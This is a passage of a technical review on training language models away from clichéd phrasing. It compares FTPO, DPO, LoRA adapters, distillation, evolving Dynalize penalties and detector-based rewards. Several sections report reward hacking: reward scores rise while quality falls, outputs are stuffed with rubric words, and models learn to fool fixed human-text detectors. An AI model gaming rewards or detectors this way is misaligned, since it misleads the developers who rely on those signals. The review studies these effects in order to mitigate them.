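The second part of the loss, the loose tether, penalises moving the logits of the rejected token and its alternatives more than 0.5 from their original values. The penalty is the square of the excess, averaged over these tokens and multiplied by 0.05. In the example, the logit for "whispered" has moved by 2.0 and the other two by 1.0 each, so the excesses are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The average of their squares is about 0.92, which adds only about 0.05 to the loss.

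The tight tether applies to all other tokens in the vocabulary. It has no free range and its multiplier is 0.4, so if each of these tokens moved by 1.0, the penalty would be 0.4. If all the tokens in the first group moved by the same amount, their penalty would be 0.0125, which is 32 times smaller. Because the tight tether's penalty is also an average, here over many thousands of tokens, it strongly discourages a general drift but does little to prevent a large rise in one unrelated word.

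A KL penalty would also keep the model near its starting point. Paech decided against it because it compares probabilities, which must sum to one, so a change to "whispered" would make the penalty act on the whole vocabulary. Penalising squared differences between logits avoids this because one logit can change without changing the others.

Paech and colleagues tested these safeguards by changing them one at a time in Gemma 3 12B. With the default settings, FTPO removed 85 per cent of the listed patterns and barely changed the model's writing score, which went from 67.8 to 67.9. When they raised the margin so far that winning alternatives never dropped out, FTPO removed 98 per cent of the patterns, but the score fell to 19.6 and the model began to repeat single words. Without the loose tether, the score was 39.7. With a tether eight times as strong as the default, the writing was fine, but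 only 56 per cent of the patterns disappeared. The method therefore works well only within a fairly narrow range of settings.

### What FTPO and DPO did to the same model

The main experiment trained Gemma 3 12B to avoid 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 listed patterns, using either FTPO or direct preference optimisation (DPO). Suppression is the reduction in listed patterns compared with the original model. Lexical diversity measures the variety of the vocabulary, with the original model set at 100. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects.

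| Model | Suppression | Writing score | Long-form score | Lexical diversity | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 88.8% | 59.0% |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101.1 | 87.6% | 55.9% |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 97.7 | 88.0% | 56.5% |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95.1 | 88.9% | 59.2% |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91.0 | 84.7% | 54.1% |
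| DPO, 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 81.9 | 86.1% | 54.9% |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 73.9 | 86.4% | 57.1% |

For every list, FTPO removed more of the patterns than DPO and did less harm to the writing. The difference was greatest for long stories, where DPO with 8,000 patterns lowered the writing score by almost half. DPO also reduced the model's lexical diversity by a quarter, although it was meant to reduce repetition. The sampler, which doesn't change the model, suppressed all the listed patterns when set to ban them completely and maintained the writing score even with 8,000 of them.

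An LLM judge gave both the writing and long-form scores. It based the writing score on spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality. Most of these criteria are good for detecting whether training has broken a model, and DPO's scores collapsed too far for a quirk of the judge to explain. But a score that stays near 68 is weak evidence about whether people enjoy the new stories more. Paech and colleagues call for human raters to repeat the test.

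The abstract's claim of a 90 per cent reduction in slop is fair for the two shorter lists but too high for the longest. Gemma's average reduction over the three lists was 89 per cent. The reduction was also 89 per cent for Mistral Small, with a list of 1,000 patterns, but only 66 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama tended to fall into repetition during training, so the researchers changed only its final layer, which turns internal activations into logits.

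According to the abstract, FTPO also maintains or improves performance on other tests. This holds for the list of 8,000 patterns, but with 2,000, Gemma's MMLU score fell by 3.1 percentage points, more than the 1.9 points it lost under DPO with 8,000. Oddly, the longest list did the least damage to the exam scores, possibly because the model received less training on each pattern. The published settings for the 2,000-pattern list limit the training set to 12,000 examples, or an average of six per pattern. If the same limit applied to 8,000 patterns, the average would be only 1.5, which would also help explain the weaker suppression.

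If a 90 per cent reduction applied equally to every phrase, "heart hammered ribs" would still appear about 119 times as often as in human text, and "Elara" about 8,550 times as often. A word that the model had used at five times the human rate would fall to half the human rate. The published percentages are totals for the whole list, so the results for individual phrases may be quite different. In principle, Li and colleagues' penalty avoids both overuse and underuse, because it fades as each word approaches its human frequency.

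### Why DPO did more damage

DPO increases the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer, and its push weakens only gradually as the gap grows. When each answer is a single token, this gap is the same logit gap that FTPO uses. In the example above, the gap between "said" and "whispered" went from −0.5 to 2.5. FTPO stops pushing at 2. The strength of DPO's push depends on the change in the gap, which is 3.0 here, and on DPO's β, which plays a similar role to the β in the KL penalty. With β at 0.1, a common value, DPO would still be pushing with 85 per cent of its initial strength.

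Training keeps widening the gap between the logits long after the alternative has become more likely than the penalised wording. Paech and colleagues found that FTPO could continue until the alternatives were more likely in nearly all the training examples, with little loss of output quality. With DPO, quality fell sharply once the alternatives were more likely in about 40 per cent of them.

A higher β makes DPO much gentler. With β at 1.0, the push in the example would fall to about a tenth of its initial strength. When Paech and colleagues tried this value with a list of 1,000 patterns, the DPO-trained model lost less than 1 per cent of its writing quality and still suppressed 74.7 per cent of the patterns, while FTPO suppressed 94.4 per cent. FTPO therefore did better than even this gentler DPO, but some of the damage in the table comes from a β that was too low for this task.

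The other weakness is that DPO doesn't control where the lost probability goes, and the preferred answer can become less likely too. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed that this happens even with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained the small model OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. Their analysis suggests that the preferred answer tends to lose more probability when the model represents the two answers similarly.

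Antislop's examples seem likely to have this problem, because "whispered" and "murmured" fill the same place in the same sentence and mean nearly the same thing. Razin and colleagues did not test such pairs, though, and Paech and colleagues did not trace where DPO's lost probability went. There is a hint of the problem in the test of FTPO without its loose tether. The alternatives gained an average of only about 0.3 logits relative to the rest of the vocabulary, compared with about 1.5 with the default settings, even though the rejected tokens fell much further. Very little of the training's effect then went towards favouring the replacement words.

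DPO also has trouble with habits that have no fixed wording. When Boggia tried to reduce "not X but Y" with DPO alone, the training failed to generalise.

### FTPO and repetition loops

Liquid AI has since used FTPO to reduce repetition, the problem that unlikelihood training was meant to solve. Models that reason at length before they answer sometimes repeat a passage, often one that begins with "Wait" or "Alternatively", until they run out of space. The company's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, which Paech wrote in July 2026, describes training models to choose another token where a loop starts.

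In an early version of the company's LFM2.5 2.6B, the token that most often began a loop was "the", which began 11 per cent of them. Banning "the" would be unworkable, but FTPO can make it less likely in the particular contexts that lead to a loop. The share of answers with loops fell from 10.2 to 1.4 per cent in LFM2.5 and from 22.9 to 1 per cent in Qwen3.5 4B. Both models also scored higher on tests because they reached an answer more often. These scores don't depend on anyone's taste in prose, so they are firmer evidence that FTPO can fix a specific fault without harming the model. However, they come from the method's inventor, and a loop is a much clearer fault than a cliché.

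Liquid AI had to stop training early, when the alternatives were winning in only about 35 per cent of examples, whereas the Antislop settings allow 85 per cent. Longer training tended to make the models worse and often created new loops. Even a successful first round could expose other tokens that started loops elsewhere, so the company recommends further rounds.

### What a phrase list leaves out

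FTPO can only remove what is on the list, and the list depends on the prompts. Paech and colleagues used fiction prompts, so their Gemma model learned to avoid fiction clichés, and they expect that professional writing would need a different list. A developer who wanted fewer "delves" in scientific abstracts would have to generate abstracts, compare them with human-written ones and train the model again.

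Some habits of AI writing have no characteristic words. According to the model card for the released version of Gemma, *gemma 3 12b it antislop*, the technique does not target "stylistic or thematic slop". A model could stop writing "heart hammered ribs" and still end every scene with a tidy moral, give every paragraph of an essay the same shape, or leave out the argument. The copy-editors whom Shaib and colleagues recruited were most likely to call a text slop when it was irrelevant, and the over-representation ratio of a word or phrase does not measure relevance.

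For the same reason, one of Antislop's more striking results needs caution. When Paech and colleagues grouped models and human authors by their most overused words and phrases, the retrained Gemma came closer to the human authors than any other model did. The training had removed the kind of pattern that this comparison counts, so the result confirms that FTPO worked but doesn't show whether the stories resemble human ones in other ways.

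Most people who use a commercial chatbot cannot use these methods, because they have access to neither the model's weights nor its token probabilities. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) points out that fine-tuning requires the weights and a new round of training for every version, while the sampler requires the token probabilities.

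A fixed list can also be out of date as soon as training ends, because the model may start to overuse the replacements. Antislop's software can look for new patterns after the first round of bans and add them, but the published settings for the 2,000-pattern list add none. Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied a method without training, in which users list banned character names in the prompt, and found that the models overused other names instead.

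## What happens to a model's writing after a habit is penalised?

Training that makes one construction less likely makes other text more likely, and a simple penalty doesn't control which text that is. The model may then use the construction far less than people do. It may also pick up a different habit, and a developer who penalises that one may soon find a third. Experiments published in 2026 recorded each of these outcomes. AI companies have described some of their attempts to fix verbal habits, but with few details.

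### Measuring overuse by genre

To know whether a penalty has gone too far, a developer needs to know how often people use the construction, which varies by genre. For "not X but Y", Boggia compares the two rates with an Epanorthosis Index:

index = density in model text / density in human text of the same genre

Density is the number of emphatic corrections per 10,000 words. An index of 1 means that the model uses them as often as people do, while higher values mean overuse and lower values underuse. The table combines results for three Claude models.

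| Genre | Human density | Model density | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic prose | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |

The differences for speeches and informal answers are only suggestive, and no other difference was statistically significant. The excess in speeches came from the two larger models, Sonnet and Opus, which had densities of 37 and 46. The smaller Haiku had a density of 15, almost exactly the human rate.

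The seven indices average 1.2, which looks close to human only because overuse in some genres offsets underuse in others. Boggia therefore proposes averaging the absolute values of the indices' logarithms, so that using a figure twice as often as people do counts the same as using it half as often. For these indices the result is about 0.65, meaning the models were typically off by a factor of about 1.9 in either direction.

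The human densities are less reliable than they look. In Boggia's Italian test, described earlier, 82 per cent of the detector's matches were genuine in model text but only 17 per cent in human text. Nobody has checked the English version. If it made the same errors, and missed equal shares of real corrections in both kinds of text, counting only the genuine cases would multiply every index by 0.82 / 0.17, or about 4.8. The index for speeches would rise to about 11, and that for informal answers to about 0.8. Most of the apparent underuse in informal answers might therefore be a counting error, and a developer who trained a model to use more corrections in such answers could be teaching it to imitate ordinary uses of "but".

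### Training the construction away

Boggia also tried to reduce the figure in Italian text by training on pairs of responses with the same content. One member of each pair used an emphatic correction, such as "I am not a consultant. I am an architect of change", and the other made the point plainly. The training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights alone and learns a small addition to some of them:

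new weights = original weights + α × (B × A)

B and A are narrow matrices with far fewer numbers than the original weights. Together they form an adapter, which a user can detach, or weaken by lowering α.

The first attempt used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 570 pairs. The adapter learned to rank the plain versions above the emphatic ones, but on new prompts the density of corrections rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. A model can learn such a ranking for the training pairs while still starting its own sentences in the old way. The increase may also be chance, because the same untrained model scored 75.4 and 61.4 in two later tests with different prompts, a larger difference than the one measured after DPO.

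The second attempt used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the plain version from each of 797 pairs. In Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, the density fell from 75.4 to 1.7. The human rates Boggia uses for Italian are about 14 for speeches and 12 for argument, so the model went from several times the human rate to a small fraction of it. The result favours SFT, but the second attempt also used more pairs and a larger adapter, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SFT.

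If full strength removes too much, a weaker setting might leave the right amount. Boggia tested five values of α on six prompts, two per genre, with six answers to each.

| Adapter strength (α) | Argument | Speeches | Promotional text | All three genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 51.3 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 61.4 |
| 0.25 | 38.2 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 55.9 |
| 0.50 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 23.4 |
| 0.75 | 12.3 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
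| 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 4.7 |

With the adapter set to 0.75, corrections appeared in argument at almost exactly the human rate but vanished from speeches. Boggia estimates that speeches need a setting of about 0.4, at which argument would still have roughly three times the human rate. At 0.25, promotional text had more corrections than with no adapter. Each genre's rate comes from only 12 short texts, so some of these differences are probably noise. Even so, any single setting would leave at least one genre with too many or too few corrections.

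A one-line instruction to avoid the construction seemed to do better. Across the three Claude models, it cut the average density from 39.6 to 10.9 in Italian speeches and from 56.9 to 17.2 in argument, both fairly close to the human rates. But none of the models was individually close to those rates. Sonnet and Opus stopped using the construction altogether, while Haiku's use only halved. If each model supplied a third of the text, Haiku still had a density of about 33 in speeches, more than twice the human rate.

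### Calibration or elimination?

Boggia uses "calibration" to mean matching the human rate in each genre. The case for it is strongest in argument. Human essays in the English sample use the figure 17.2 times per 10,000 words. A model that never uses it has to find another way to reject a mistaken explanation before giving the right one, or leave the rejection out.

The weakness of a target rate is that it counts every use equally. A doctor's correction, "It's not a cold, it's pneumonia," and a slogan, "It's not a course, it's a journey," each add one to the total. A model could match the human rate exactly even if all its uses were slogans. Readers who object to the slogans would want none of them, and would have no reason to want fewer real corrections.

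The two aims would be compatible if software could separate empty corrections from useful ones. Even people find this difficult. The two annotators who labelled the Italian passages had a Cohen's κ of only 0.35. Until someone builds a better detector, a developer has to accept either some empty corrections or the loss of some useful ones. That loss would do more harm in an argumentative essay than in an advertisement. A stock phrase such as "voice barely above a whisper" has many adequate substitutes, so nearly eliminating it does little harm. Calibration therefore makes most sense for constructions that serve a purpose in the text.

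The human rate is a rough target. Boggia's Italian figure for argument comes from a single author, Beccaria, and the figure for speeches comes from a small set of old orations. Boggia also recommends checking whether a repaired text keeps its meaning and whether human readers find its style appropriate, but has so far measured only the density. The SFT adapter's outputs looked coherent on informal inspection, but that kind of inspection could miss a small change of meaning.

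### New habits in place of old ones

Even a full set of densities would cover only the construction under study. *Qwen3-4B with the AI writing tics trained out* (Kannike, 2026) describes what happened to the rest of one small model's prose. The work was a home project on a laptop, with 40 test prompts and no blind test with readers, so it can show how such training goes wrong but not how often.

Kannike wrote a detector that gives each text a slop score, a weighted count of habits per 1,000 words. The habits include em dashes, "it's not X, it's Y", lists of three, short fragments for emphasis and words such as "delve". Human writing usually scores under 15, while the original model, Qwen3 4B, averaged 121.

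The training used distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. Kannike gave a "teacher" version of the model an instruction to write plainly, made some edits to its internal workings, and had it answer 288 prompts. Kannike kept the answers that passed the detector and some basic quality checks, then trained a LoRA adapter to produce similar answers without the instruction. The score was about 20 after the first round. The resulting model became part of the teacher for the second round, which lowered the score to 9.9.

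By that measure, the second-round model wrote like a person, but Kannike read its answers and found them bad. An opinion piece about a company's new software never took a position. A personal blog post about moving to a new city turned into a story about a family with a leaking flat, and an article on houseplants cited a university study that doesn't exist. The model also joined its sentences with ", which" or ", so" 28 times as often as the original model did.

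The last habit came from Kannike's instructions to the teacher to join sentences with "because", "so", "but" and "which". The detector didn't count these joins, so nothing stopped two rounds of imitation from amplifying them. Any instruction that recommends a particular construction could have the same effect.

For the third round, Kannike added checks for whether each answer did what the prompt asked. For example, an opinion piece had to state a position early, and a personal reflection had to be in the first person. The original model's answers passed these checks 78 per cent of the time, and the second-round model's only 60 per cent. Other checks counted the new joins and invented studies. The teacher now wrote three answers per prompt, and at least one passed every check for 161 of the 288 prompts.

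The model trained on those 161 answers did what the prompt asked 80 per cent of the time, and its slop score was 12.5. Invented studies and percentages almost disappeared. Clauses joined with ", which" fell from 1.4 to 0.3 per 100 words, but that is still about six times the original rate if the earlier comparison counted the same joins.

The slop score did not distinguish the bad version, which invented studies, from the better one, and a developer who relied on the score alone would have released the bad version. Kannike scored two technically equivalent forms of the final model and got 10.2 and 12.5 because of sampling differences alone. That gap is almost as large as the one between the second and third rounds.

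Kannike calls the final model's voice flat, with runs of short declarative sentences, and says its personal pieces read like diary entries. The model often invents names and places, such as a coffee shop on Maple Street run by a woman called Maria, because every round favoured answers with concrete detail. It also tends to exceed the requested length. The detector measures none of these faults, so a fourth round that penalised them would need new checks.

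OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar problem in ChatGPT. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and a later model used the word even more. OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality that produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore used the word, on average, about 78 times as often as other responses.

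OpenAI used a reward meant to encourage a model's Nerdy personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but the words became more common by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in which rewarded answers contained the words, later training reused some of those answers as supervised fine-tuning examples, and the next model used the words more freely.

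OpenAI removed the reward that favoured whimsical creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. Removing the reward should be safer than penalising goblins, because a penalty would have left the model with a reward for mentioning some other creature. The data already contained several others, including raccoons, trolls and pigeons. Filtering can also remove too much. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a filter that deleted every creature would have removed ordinary writing about animals.

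### Penalties that change during training

Kannike and OpenAI found new habits in their models after training, when a person noticed something odd. A system called Dynalize looks for new habits during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tests it on story writing and on replies to patients in mental-health counselling. In both tasks, the main reward comes from a reward model fitted to human preferences. The reward model for stories is from LitBench, a collection of human choices between pairs of stories.

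Dynalize adds three parts to ordinary reinforcement learning:

- **The proposer** is a large language model that looks for bad habits. Every five training steps, it reads 32 recent answers with their reward scores and looks for flaws in the higher-scoring ones, since training already discourages the rest. It describes a flaw in a sentence or two, precisely enough for another model to recognise it in a single answer.
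- **The buffer** is the list of penalties in force. It gains at most one penalty at a time and drops any that no answer in the current sample triggers.
- **The judge** is a smaller, faster language model that checks every answer against the whole list.

The reward for an answer is then

r = r_RM − λ × Σh

where r_RM is the reward model's score, each h is 1 if the answer shows a listed flaw and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of each penalty. Baldo and colleagues set λ to 0.5.

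Suppose the reward model scores one story 12.2 and another 11.0. Without penalties, training would favour the first. If the judge finds four listed flaws in the first story and none in the second, the first story's reward falls to 12.2 − 0.5 × 4 = 10.2, and training favours the second. With only two flaws, the first story would have scored 11.2 and still won. Training can therefore favour an answer with penalised flaws if the reward model scores it high enough to offset the penalty.

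Training compares each answer with the average reward for 16 answers to the same prompt. If all 16 answers share a habit, taking half a point from each also lowers the average by half a point, so the penalty has no effect. Such penalties work only while some answers are still free of the habit, so it helps to catch habits early.

Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 35B-A3B for 200 steps with and without Dynalize. They measured quality with two benchmarks that were not used in the reward. Paech's EQ-Bench Creative Writing scores stories from 0 to 100, and MindEval scores simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6. Both use an LLM judge.

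| Training | Stories, best | Stories, final | Counselling, best | Counselling, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 3.92 | 3.80 |

With the reward model alone, the benchmark scores rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. Over the last quarter of training, the reward model gave the unpenalised stories an average of 12.19 and the Dynalize stories 10.93, but the Dynalize stories scored higher on the benchmark. Their benchmark scores also fell from their peaks, but by much less.

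The unpenalised model's stories all drifted towards one theme, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. The share of its counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. With Dynalize, that share grew in the same way at first, until a penalty covering such openings took effect.

Many of the penalties are for habits that no phrase list could capture. In stories, these include villains who give up their beliefs after one short speech, endings that repeat the moral for several paragraphs, and stakes that become cosmic (the proposer's example was a sheep whose existence prevents the destruction of a continent). FTPO, the method that trains a model away from listed phrases, works on single tokens, so it could not target habits like these.

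One counselling penalty avoids the overshoot that Boggia found because it applies only to replies with em dashes between nearly every clause. Such replies disappeared within a few steps and the buffer dropped the penalty, but the model still used dashes. They appear in three of the four sample replies that Baldo and colleagues published from the end of training. A penalty for every dash would have kept pushing the model towards using none.

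Other penalties look more doubtful. Five of the 20 for counselling penalise, in slightly different words, explaining why an exercise works or why a symptom matters. Baldo and colleagues used a filter to keep duplicates off the list, but a reply that explained a breathing exercise could still lose half a point more than once for the same fault. Some patients may also want the explanation. The penalties for stories would lower the score of a novel told through official documents, or one whose characters give long philosophical speeches. The proposer's taste therefore partly determines what the model learns, and Dynalize has no step for a person to approve penalties.

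GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, was both the proposer and the benchmark judge, so it may have given higher scores to stories that followed its own advice. Baldo and colleagues checked for this bias in counselling by having two other models rate the same conversations, and both found a gain at least as large as GLM's. They report no such check for stories, and no human readers rated either set of texts. The gain of 5.7 points in story quality is therefore less certain than the improvement in variety, which is clear from the disappearance of near-universal "galactic" stories.

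### Can a better reward model end the chase?

Developers would not need to keep applying penalties if they could correct the reward model once. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling. They built about 15,000 new comparisons in which the preferred reply triggered no penalties and the rejected reply triggered at least one, added them to the roughly 30,000 original comparisons, and trained a new reward model.

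The new model was about as accurate as the old one on held-out comparisons (78.6 per cent compared with 78.5). When Baldo and colleagues used it to train the counsellor, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. They describe the flaws that Dynalize found this time as mostly different. That may overstate the change, because about half of the 15 new penalties have close counterparts on the first list, including those for asking several questions at once and for restating at length what the patient said.

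One new flaw was curtness, the opposite of the padding that made up most of the first list. The proposer flagged replies that ended a conversation with a bare "Night." or "Talk soon." The new comparisons had trained the reward model to prefer replies without padding, and it seems to have overcorrected, though Baldo and colleagues didn't test this. A second correction in favour of warmth might well bring some of the padding back.

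Another version of the experiment gave the reward model more context, because opening a reply with "Okay" looks harmless until it recurs across a conversation. The counsellor wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored later replies with the earlier ones as context. Reward hacking still occurred, and the proposer found some of the same habits.

Another option is to replace the reward model with a rubric, a written list of criteria that an LLM judge applies to each answer. Baldo and colleagues cite Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 among the models trained this way, and point out that a rubric can reward only what its writers thought to include. Rubrics can also need continual repair. *AMARIS* (2026) describes a system in which a language model checks training outputs for signs of cheating and recommends either a fix for the loophole or a stricter standard. Examples of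 cheating include stuffing an answer with words from the rubric or making it longer.

Dynalize requires the judge to read every training answer, and the proposer can find a habit only after it has appeared in several of them. By the end of training in counselling, the unpenalised model's replies had more than four listed flaws on average, almost three times as many as at the start, while the Dynalize model's had fewer than two. The starting figure must have been about one and a half, so the penalties mostly stopped habits from spreading and did little to remove those the model already had.

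### What developers disclose

The companies that make the most widely used chatbots have published much less about how they handle stock phrasing. Many of the fixes they have made public are instructions to the model rather than changes to its training. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, which are the instructions Claude receives at the start of each conversation. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found a new rule in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 against saying "genuinely", "honestly" or "straightforward". The reason given in the prompt is that such words "come off as disingenuous".

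*What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt* (2026) calls the rule a "hot fix", a quick repair for a fault that training left behind. An earlier article on the same website, *Comparing system prompts across Claude versions* (2025), reported that the hot fixes for Claude 3.7 were all missing from the prompt for Claude 4.0, and inferred that Anthropic had fixed those faults in post-training. The Claude 4.0 prompt also added a rule against opening a reply by calling the user's question good or fascinating. Anthropic has not confirmed the inference, but if it is right, the company repeats the Dynalize cycle more slowly, with one round per model instead of one every five training steps.

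A hot fix to the system prompt also reaches only some users. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, changes to these prompts don't apply to the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. Those companies have to write their own rules or accept the model's habits.

OpenAI's best-known fix, for em dashes, depends on users asking for it. heise online's *Sam Altman* reports that the company's chief executive announced that ChatGPT would now avoid the dashes if users asked it to in their custom instructions. The default stayed the same. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT achieves a new level of intelligence* notes that some users replied with examples of ChatGPT ignoring the request. The improvement probably came from ChatGPT following instructions better in general, which would leave the underlying habit unchanged.

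Anthropic also promised less stock phrasing in Fable 5.1, and testers for Every's *Fable 5.1 vibe check* noticed fewer signs of AI writing after about a week of use. But some of its answers are denser than Fable 5's, with longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the effort to remove stock phrases caused this.

OpenAI's article on goblins is the most informative of these accounts because it identifies the reward at fault and gives figures for its effect. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction against goblins to Codex, its coding assistant. The article doesn't show how often a model trained entirely after the fix mentions goblins, or whether any other word became more common. None of these accounts lists the phrases penalised in training or gives the size of any penalty. Outside researchers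 can count words in the output of successive models, but without that information they can't separate the effect of a penalty from that of new training data or a line in the system prompt.

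## What happens when a classifier of human and machine text supplies the reward?

A penalty works only on habits that a person or language model has already identified, or that appear on a phrase list. A classifier trained on human and machine text doesn't need the habits identified in advance, because it learns whatever differences separate the two. Reinforcement learning can use the classifier's output as the reward, so that a model gets a higher reward for text the classifier scores as more human.

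The result depends largely on whether the classifier changes during training. A fixed detector has learned from machine text that existed when it was built, but reinforcement learning soon leads the writing model to produce different kinds of text. A discriminator keeps learning because developers retrain it on the model's latest output.

### Fixed detectors and their blind spots

If a detector has learned that machine text is formal and carefully punctuated, reinforcement learning will favour informal, carelessly punctuated text, including some that no person would write. The detector may score even that text as human because its training data contained nothing like it. An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal this weakness if the test texts come from the same sources as the training texts, but reinforcement learning tends to find it. *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*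 showed, when Llama 2 was a current model, that reinforcement learning can lower the accuracy of fixed detectors.

The quality of the writing can suffer too. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion chatbot, based on Qwen3 32B, to talk more like a person. At first, the reward came from existing language models that judged whether a reply was written by a human. The reward kept rising while the chatbot produced strange replies that no person would mistake for human ones. Zhang and colleagues saved such replies as a hard test and trained two judges of their own, one that read only the reply and one that also read the preceding conversation. The table shows how often each judge was right.

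| Judge | Ordinary test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Trained judge, reply only | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained judge, reply and conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

The reply-only judge had the better figures, but it failed badly as a reward because the chatbot learned to write natural-sounding replies that ignored the logic of the conversation. A person could easily write "Haha, same here", but hardly in answer to news of a death, and a judge that reads only the reply can't see what it is answering. Zhang and colleagues found the other judge usable as a reward, even though it got about two-thirds of the hard test wrong. A classifier's accuracy on saved text is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward.

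The usable judge also stayed fixed during training, so longer training might have exposed blind spots in it as well. On a public test of human-likeness, the model's score rose from 2.85 to 3.08 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and to 3.12 after the last stage. That stage also included a separate reward for empathy, so it is unclear whether the human-likeness judge contributed even the final 0.04 points.

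In *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?*, Zheng (2026) removed a fixed detector's reward from the training of a Chinese rewriting system. The output passed for human about as often as before but scored lower on an automatic measure of fluency.

### A classifier that keeps learning

The idea of retraining the classifier comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Ho and Ermon (2016) applied it to behaviour in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, training a model to control a simulated body, such as a walking humanoid, using only recordings of an expert controller and no score for doing well.

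The usual method, behavioural cloning, trains the learner to choose the expert's action in each recorded situation. A small mistake can then put the learner in a situation the recordings don't cover, where it is likely to make a bigger one. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, alternates between updating a discriminator to separate the learner's behaviour from the expert's and updating the learner to behave in ways the discriminator attributes to the expert. On the humanoid, GAIL matched the expert even with the fewest recordings, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60 per cent of the expert's performance. Cloning did better on Reacher, a simpler task, where it needed fewer recordings than GAIL.

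In SFT, which resembles behavioural cloning, the model predicts each token from preceding human-written text during training, but in use it must continue its own text. A discriminator scores complete texts written by the model, so it can penalise faults that build up over a passage.

Early text generators trained this way produced worse text than those given ordinary next-token training, according to *TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2020). Wu and colleagues suspected that the classifiers were too weak to give a reliable signal. The reward also kept changing as the classifier learned, which made the updates noisy. Some early comparisons had hidden the lower quality of the text by fixing the temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens, at a level poorly suited to ordinary models.

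TextGAIL started with two pretrained language models, GPT-2 as the writer and RoBERTa as the discriminator. The discriminator compared a human text and a generated text for the same prompt, and the reward was the probability it gave that the generated text was the human one. Wu and colleagues also limited the size of each update and added human texts with a constant reward to the writer's training.

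Wu and colleagues then asked crowdworkers to compare TextGAIL's texts with those of GPT-2 after ordinary fine-tuning. For story endings, the workers preferred TextGAIL in 60.5 per cent of comparisons and the ordinary model in 23.4 per cent. They also preferred TextGAIL, by 59.6 to 34.6 per cent, on a task of writing a sentence from given words. There was no significant difference for image captions or news sentences, both of which the models wrote without a prompt. The texts in all these tasks averaged only 11 to 27 words, and the researchers suspected that the discriminator's signal got worse as texts grew longer.

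### How VARL combines two rewards

A discriminator rewards resemblance to human work, whether or not the work is any good. Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, developed at MIT, adds a separate check of quality or correctness, called the verifier. The reward for an answer is

(1 if it passes the verifier, otherwise 0) × (probability that a human wrote it)

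The discriminator supplies the probability. The verifier is a set of tests for computer code and an LLM judge for stories. The judge passes a story if it rates it above a human-written story for the same prompt. "Verifiable" applies only loosely to stories, since the verdict depends on the judge's preferences.

Take three stories for one prompt. Story A beats the human story but gets only 0.2 from the discriminator, story B beats it and gets 0.6, and story C loses to it but gets 0.9. The last column shows what would happen if the two parts were added instead of multiplied.

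| Story | Verifier | Discriminator | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| B | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

With the product, story C earns nothing, although it looks the most human. VARL puts correctness first in the sense that a human style earns no reward if the answer fails. The average reward for the three stories is about 0.27, so training makes story B more likely and story C less likely. Story A also becomes slightly less likely, even though it beat the human story, because story B did so in a more human way.

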